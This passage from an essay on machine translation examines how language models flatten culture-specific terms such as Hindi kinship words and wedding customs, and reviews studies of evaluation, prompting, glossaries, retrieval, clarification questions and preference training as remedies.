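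Raters also bring their own preferences, as the students and professors who judged *Dream of the Red Chamber* did. Even the two professionals who scored CanMT's translations for cultural adaptation often disagreed. Their rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.42, which means that, ties aside, they put about 71% of pairs in the same order. Averaging such scores hides disagreements that may be about the aims of a translation rather than its quality, so it is better to give each group the questions it can answer.

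### A test with matched items

A better test would begin with pairs of short, unpublished passages that differ in one distinction. A Hindi pair could differ only in whether the *mama* or the *chacha* pays for a wedding, and a Turkish pair only in whether the witness says *gördü* or *görmüş*. Each would have a control pair that differs in a detail that isn't culture-specific, such as whether a character is a dentist or a lawyer, to show how often the translator loses ordinary details. Members of the source community would write the passages and, before seeing any translation, record how much each distinction matters for a given purpose.

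Models and professional translators would then translate the same passages with the same context and word limit. They would translate each passage for several stated purposes, such as a medical record, a novel and a subtitle, and once with no stated purpose. At least two people should translate each passage, because one translator's choice may be a matter of taste. Their translations would also separate flattening from unavoidable loss by showing whether anyone could convey the distinction within the word limit. For summaries, the equal-length comparison of the shoe-stealing game and the tin cans would serve the same function.

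Readers who don't know the source language would see one translation and say whether the man who paid was the mother's brother, the father's brother, or whether the text doesn't specify. The third option distinguishes readers who know that something is missing, and can ask about it, from those who confidently pick the wrong uncle and have no reason to ask. Raters from the source culture would separately check whether the translation gives a false picture of the custom, and bilingual raters would look for notes or other signs of a substitution.

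The flattening rate would be the share of items that meet three conditions: the distinction mattered for the purpose, at least one human translator conveyed it, and the model replaced it with something broader or more familiar without telling the reader. Mistakes, such as *chacha* (father's brother) for *mama* (mother's brother), would be counted separately. Variety across the whole set would also be measured separately, because a model could pass every item and still give every story the same voice.

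Studies should report results separately for each purpose a translation serves. If a model and the human translators both write "uncle" in 70% of the subtitles, the model's choice is probably normal for subtitles. But if the translators write "uncle" in 5% of the medical records and the model still does in 70%, the model isn't adapting its translation to the purpose. If it also translates the words for "dentist" and "lawyer" correctly in nearly every record, general inaccuracy can't explain the difference.

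## How flattening can be reduced

A translator who knows that a memoir is for American readers, and that the writer's *mama* is a mother's brother, can usually find suitable English. Most remedies for flattening give a model the same kind of help, by stating the purpose, defining a term or supplying a missing fact. Others train the model to prefer different translations. Nobody seems to have tested any of these remedies on matched items. The available studies measured preference, tone or accuracy, so they give only indirect evidence of how much flattening a remedy would prevent.

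### Which versions bilingual readers preferred

The sentence about a long *sobremesa* comes from a dataset that Bremerman and colleagues built to compare compensation strategies. It covers 13 types of difficulty. Five are linguistic (words for things that other cultures don't name, words more or less specific than their usual equivalents, word order, verb forms and other inflections), five are figurative (sound, the look of the writing, puns, idioms and slang), and three are cultural (religion, history and customs). For each type, GPT-4o wrote 100 sentences in Spanish and 100 in Japanese, following examples from experts. It then translated each sentence into English seven times, for a total of 18,200 translations. Experts checked a tenth of the sentences and accepted at least 95% as real examples of their type.

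One of the seven translations followed no stated strategy. The other six each used borrowing, a note, a paraphrase, a calque, an adaptation or a list of options (such as "He/she went home" for a Spanish sentence that doesn't give the person's sex). For each sentence, three bilingual people recruited online ranked the seven versions. A strategy's score was the average of 1/rank, so first place counted as 1, second as 0.5 and seventh as 0.14.

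Notes scored highest on average and borrowed words lowest, though borrowing did better for customs and calques did well for religious references. Lists of options worked best for words like "uncle", where English is often less specific than the source. That result should be interpreted with some care, because a Hindi *mama* isn't ambiguous and "mother's brother" translates it exactly. A list is more useful when the source leaves open something that English has to state.

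The raters' preferences also depended on the language and the setting. Adaptation did fairly well for Spanish but came last for Japanese. Raters liked notes even more when they imagined reading a textbook and less when they imagined watching a film, though even then notes came first. Some raters never mentioned the film in their comments, so they may have ignored the instruction to imagine it.

A score based on 1/rank gives most of its weight to first places. A version ranked first by half the raters and last by the other half would score 0.57, but one ranked second by everyone would score 0.50. Notes could therefore get the highest score even if many raters disliked them, although the moderate agreement among raters makes this less likely.

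Bilingual raters are also questionable judges of notes, because they already knew what a sobremesa is and couldn't show whether the note would help somebody who had never heard the word. They also saw all seven versions together, and the one with a note is bound to look the most complete.

Another problem is that the ranking partly reflects how well GPT-4o carried out each strategy. For example, its options for *sobremesa*, "after-dinner conversation/afternoon/meal time", are confusing where the Spanish was clear. GPT-4o also built every sentence around a translation difficulty, so a note was always relevant. Readers might find repeated notes much less welcome in a novel with several such terms on a page.

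### Finding the difficulty before translating

Bremerman and colleagues propose splitting translation into three steps. The system identifies the type of mismatch *u* in the source *f*, chooses a strategy *c* that suits the mismatch and the medium *m*, and then writes the translation *e*. They express this as a product, which reads from right to left:

P(e | f, u, m, c) · P(c | f, u, m) · P(u | f)

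Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system notices 70% of culture-specific items, chooses a suitable strategy for 80% of those, and carries it out well 90% of the time. About half of the items would get through all three steps (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.50). This product is the probability of one route to a translation, and the total probability would include every route that leads to the same words. The researchers have not built such a system, but they tested a simple version of the first step by asking Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, whether each of 230 Spanish sentences contained a difficulty. It was right 70% of the time without examples and 76% with one example of each type. Always answering yes would have been right 57% of the time.

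Zamaraeva and colleagues' work on Soviet comedies suggests that newer models also have trouble with this step. The researchers took 71 famous lines from an online poll of Russian speakers, so they didn't have to decide which lines mattered. Current models searching the web found most of the lines, but programs that estimate translation difficulty did not find them. A person then approved a short explanation of why each line was hard to translate. With these explanations, older models improved a little and the strongest ones, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, improved much more. GPT-6 Sol came close to the human-approved translations on most of the five films. The models' own explanations helped less.

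Yuan and colleagues found that models often knew the meaning of an expression and still translated it badly, which seems to contradict this. But their quiz pointed the model to the expression, and finding it is the hardest part. They also tested older models. Yuan and colleagues then tried a two-stage method, in which the model first listed the culture-specific items and then translated. Their results table is ambiguously labeled, but on the most natural reading, contextual accuracy rose by 0.07 to 0.32 points out of 7 for three Qwen2.5 models. It did not rise for a small Llama model, whose cultural adaptation got worse.

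Listing the culturally specific items first adds a step, but it gives the user something to check. It can also do harm, because if the explanation of *joota chupai* is wrong, the model may repeat the mistake more confidently in the translation. Someone who knows the culture can prevent this, but has to be paid for every new text.

### Stating the reader and the purpose

An easier method is to tell the model who will read the translation. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate each of five workplace emails from American English into Japanese with three different prompts. The shortest only asked for a translation. Another described a subordinate in the US writing to a Japanese supervisor and asked for a polite tone. The longest added rules of Japanese business etiquette. Fifty native speakers of Japanese rated all 15 translations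 from 1 to 7.

| Prompt | Appropriateness of tone | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| "Translate" only | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Reader and purpose | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Reader, purpose and etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Naming the reader in the prompt reliably improved the tone. Adding etiquette rules did not reliably improve the results further, though only the longest prompt scored clearly higher than the shortest on willingness to comply. The gains were small because even the plain translations scored well. Tenzer and colleagues expect short prompts to work less well for languages with little training text.

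Asking for cultural fit can produce a translation that suits its readers better but represents its author less accurately. In one email, an American writer requests two more days for a report, explaining that a colleague's dashboard is out of date. The translation whose prompt included etiquette rules and asked for humility added the phrase "my failure to check properly". The researchers count this as a typically Japanese way to soften a request, but it makes the writer admit a fault that the English doesn't mention. The raters never saw the English, so they couldn't object to the addition.

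Haznitrama and Oh tested longer instructions with seven newer models on about 1,090 difficult film and television scenes. The models met 36.4% of the checklist requirements when simply asked to translate. Describing the scene raised this to 40.3%, a structured brief raised it to 49.0%, and adding notes on the two cultures raised it to 51.3%. Most of the improvement came from the structured brief, which asked the translator to consider what the speaker was trying to do. The gain from the cultural notes may be partly circular, since the model that wrote the checklists had the same notes.

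More forceful instructions don't always help. *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning* (2026) describes a system for Indigenous languages of the Americas that prompts the model to keep culturally specific nouns "when appropriate". Stricter rules, such as always putting the noun first, made the results worse. In CanMT, broad requests for semantic or communicative translation also did little for particular expressions. Asking a model to "keep the family relationships exact" is probably more useful than asking it to "be culturally sensitive", which can lead it to add local color like the Eid egg hunts in the mathematics problems.

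### Looking terms up

A prompt can't supply a name that neither the user nor the model knows. The Italian title of *The Catcher in the Rye* is *Il Giovane Holden*, so a literal translation of an Italian question about it would ask for the plot of "The Young Holden". In *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs*, Conia, Lee and colleagues (2024) address this with Wikidata, a public database that records the names of millions of people, places and works in many languages. Their system works as follows:

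1. It turns the source sentence into an embedding and compares it with embeddings of Wikidata entries. Each entry includes a description as well as a name, which helps separate a book from a film with the same title.
2. It retrieves up to three of the closest entries.
3. It adds their names in both languages to the source, for example "Il Giovane Holden → The Catcher in the Rye".
4. It passes the sentence, the names and the entries' embeddings to a translation model trained to use them.

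The researchers tested the system on short English questions that people had translated into ten languages, about 5,000 per language. NLLB-200 gave an accepted version of the name 17.9% of the time, GPT-4 25.3%, and the best version of the new system 41.1%. But in Chinese, all versions of the system did worse than GPT-4. The system retrieved three entries, which included the right one 92% of the time, so retrieval was rarely the problem. Even when the researchers supplied the correct entry, the translator got around half of the names wrong.

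Later work has mostly refined parts of this process. *Enhancing Entity Aware Machine Translation with Multi-task Learning* (2025) reports that a small model translated better when it also learned to recognize names. The system in *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) gives a language model information from the correct Wikidata entry, which the test supplied. Neither result shows that a system can find a culture-specific item that nobody has pointed out.

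All of this concerns names, which usually have a settled form in the other language, unlike many kinship terms and customs. The test also included only things with an English name and a Wikipedia page, which excludes many of the things English speakers are least likely to know.

A glossary works the same way for ordinary words. A family could give the model a line such as "*mama*: mother's brother" with every chapter of a memoir. Huang and colleagues (2026), whom Zamaraeva and colleagues cite, found that explanations written by people substantially improved translations of classical Chinese texts. However, someone has to write and maintain the entries, and rigid ones can cause mistakes. A glossary that always defines *sobremesa* as talk after a meal will cause mistranslations on a computer shop's page about desktops, and the Bangla word *chacha* may refer to an older stranger rather than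 an uncle.

A lexical-gap database could flag words that have no single equivalent. For example, an entry showing that "uncle" covers five Hindi words might prompt a system to look for more information before picking one. Nobody seems to have published a test of a current language model connected to such a database.

Definitions also make it possible to check a note for invented details. The first step of ACRE, Han and colleagues' scorer, would catch a note with the invented detail that the groom's shoes go to a temple. But under the instructions for that step, a "boring but factually correct translation" is acceptable, so a note that reads only "a wedding ritual" would pass.

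### Asking which uncle

If an English email says "My uncle called" and nothing else about him, then to choose the right Hindi word, a translation system has to ask the writer how the two are related, because no database contains that information. Human interpreters already check with speakers in this way, and *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025) lists resolving errors with the speaker among the practices that automatic interpreters could learn from.

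The system first has to detect that it needs to ask. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) reports that language models often have trouble representing ambiguity, and that researchers have used the variety in a model's answers as a rough sign of it. If a model translates the email ten times and writes *chacha* in six and *mama* in four, it should ask. But a model that writes *chacha* every time would look certain even though it is still guessing, so a list of known gaps would be a better trigger in that case.

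The question also has to get enough information to choose one word. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) requires a clarification to leave only one answer and to keep the meaning of the original. "Is he on your mother's side or your father's?" isn't enough, since either answer still leaves more than one possible Hindi word. "How exactly are you related?" is better, and the user can answer it without knowing any Hindi.

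A system that asked the user to clarify every "you", "we" and "brother" would be slow and tedious to use. Asking makes sense when a wrong guess could matter and the user is likely to know the answer. Someone translating an old letter may not know which uncle the writer meant. In that case, the system should use the least specific wording that the target language allows and mention the uncertainty.

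A related method helps people check translations they can't read. *AskQE* (2025) generates questions about the source and answers them twice, once from the source and once from a back-translation. Different answers suggest a translation error. If a Hindi speaker's *mama* becomes "uncle" in English and *chacha* in the back-translation, the answer to "Whose brother is he?" will change from the mother's to the father's. But like any check that relies on back-translation, it will miss the lost distinction if the back-translation happens to restore *mama*.

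### Training on readers' preferences

Developers can change a model's default behavior by training it on pairs of translations in which one is marked as preferred. The preferences can come from people or from automatic quality scores, as *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) explains. Automatic scores are inexpensive, but a model can't learn to avoid generic replacements from scores that fail to detect them.

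*Tower+* (2025) presents a family of translation models trained using professional linguists' corrections of machine translations, with each corrected version treated as preferable to the original. This method uses corrections that already exist, but linguists who edit for smooth prose may themselves remove culturally specific terms. One common training algorithm gave little or no improvement in translation over the earlier stage of training, and another did better.

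*CARE* (2025) comes closer to using the judgments of people from the source culture. It trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on answers that people had rated for how well they suited a culture. Three algorithms worked about equally well, but the models were tested on answering questions, not on translation. Nobody seems to have trained a translation model on the judgments of source-culture readers and then counted how often it flattened culture-specific items.

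Bremerman and colleagues suggest using their rankings for this kind of training. Their raters liked notes, which could become a problem because training can turn a modest majority preference into a nearly constant habit, as in the *diya* example. Training examples should therefore state the text's purpose, so that the model learns to add notes to textbooks and leave them out of subtitles. Raters from one city or caste may also reward a description of a custom that others don't recognize, and the model would then repeat it to everyone.

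### One sentence about a wedding

Suppose an Indian groom writes *Mere mama ne joota chupai ke paise diye*, "My mother's brother paid the *joota chupai* money." The table gives illustrative English versions, not actual model output.

| Approach | English version | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No help | "My uncle paid for a wedding ritual." | Flattens both terms and suggests that he paid for a ceremony |
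| Glossary for both terms | "My mother's brother paid the *joota chupai* money." | Most readers won't know the custom |
| Note | The same sentence, followed by "(At weddings in northern India, the bride's sisters steal the groom's shoes and return them for a payment.)" | 26 words instead of 8 |
| Prompt asking for a subtitle | "My uncle paid to get my shoes back." | Loses the side of the family and the name of the custom |
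| Adaptation | "My uncle paid to get the tin cans off my car." | Gives a false picture of the wedding |

For a memoir, a combination would work better: "My mother's brother paid the *joota chupai* money to get my stolen shoes back." This keeps the family relationship and the name of the custom in 14 words, without brackets, and readers can work out roughly what happened.

Adding that he paid "my bride's sisters" would state as fact something the groom doesn't say, since cousins or friends may have taken the shoes. The note avoids this by describing only what usually happens. A model asked to make the scene vivid could go further and add marigolds and a brass band. These details would be believable, and an American reader couldn't tell that the groom never mentioned them.

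Repeating the Hindi term in every sentence would make an ordinary wedding look exotic. The writer could introduce *joota chupai* once and then say "the shoes", and explain who the uncle is and then use his name.

### What users can do, and what only developers can

*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) points out that professional translators receive a brief, which tells them what the translation is for, where it will appear and what its readers know. Many people who use machine translation don't realize that this matters. They can give a language model the same information in two or three sentences:

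"Translate this memoir for my American in-laws, who have never been to an Indian wedding. Keep family relationships exact. First list any customs or words without a close English equivalent, and ask me about anything you would have to guess."

Nobody has tested this exact wording, but the studies of prompts and of two-stage translation support its parts. Including the whole chapter instead of one sentence gives the model more clues about who is who. Afterwards, the user can ask which terms the model replaced or explained, and check each explanation. This check is best done by someone who knows the source culture, such as the groom, because the in-laws would find it hard.

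Some translation apps accept only the text to be translated, but users can still reword it. The pregnant woman whose *mama* has hemophilia can say *meri maa ke bhai*, "my mother's brother", which makes the app much less likely to write "my uncle". This works only for people who already know that English has no separate word for a mother's brother, and a patient in a clinic shouldn't have to know that.

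Developers can make the app ask, or show the doctor "mother's brother" by default. They can also connect a translator to glossaries, mark substitutions so that readers can open the original term, and pay people from the source culture to write definitions and judge translations. Users can't add a missing word to a model's training data or change what its raters rewarded. Users also can't easily fix a mistaken explanation that the model gives to everyone else, so developers need to give the people it describes a way to correct it.
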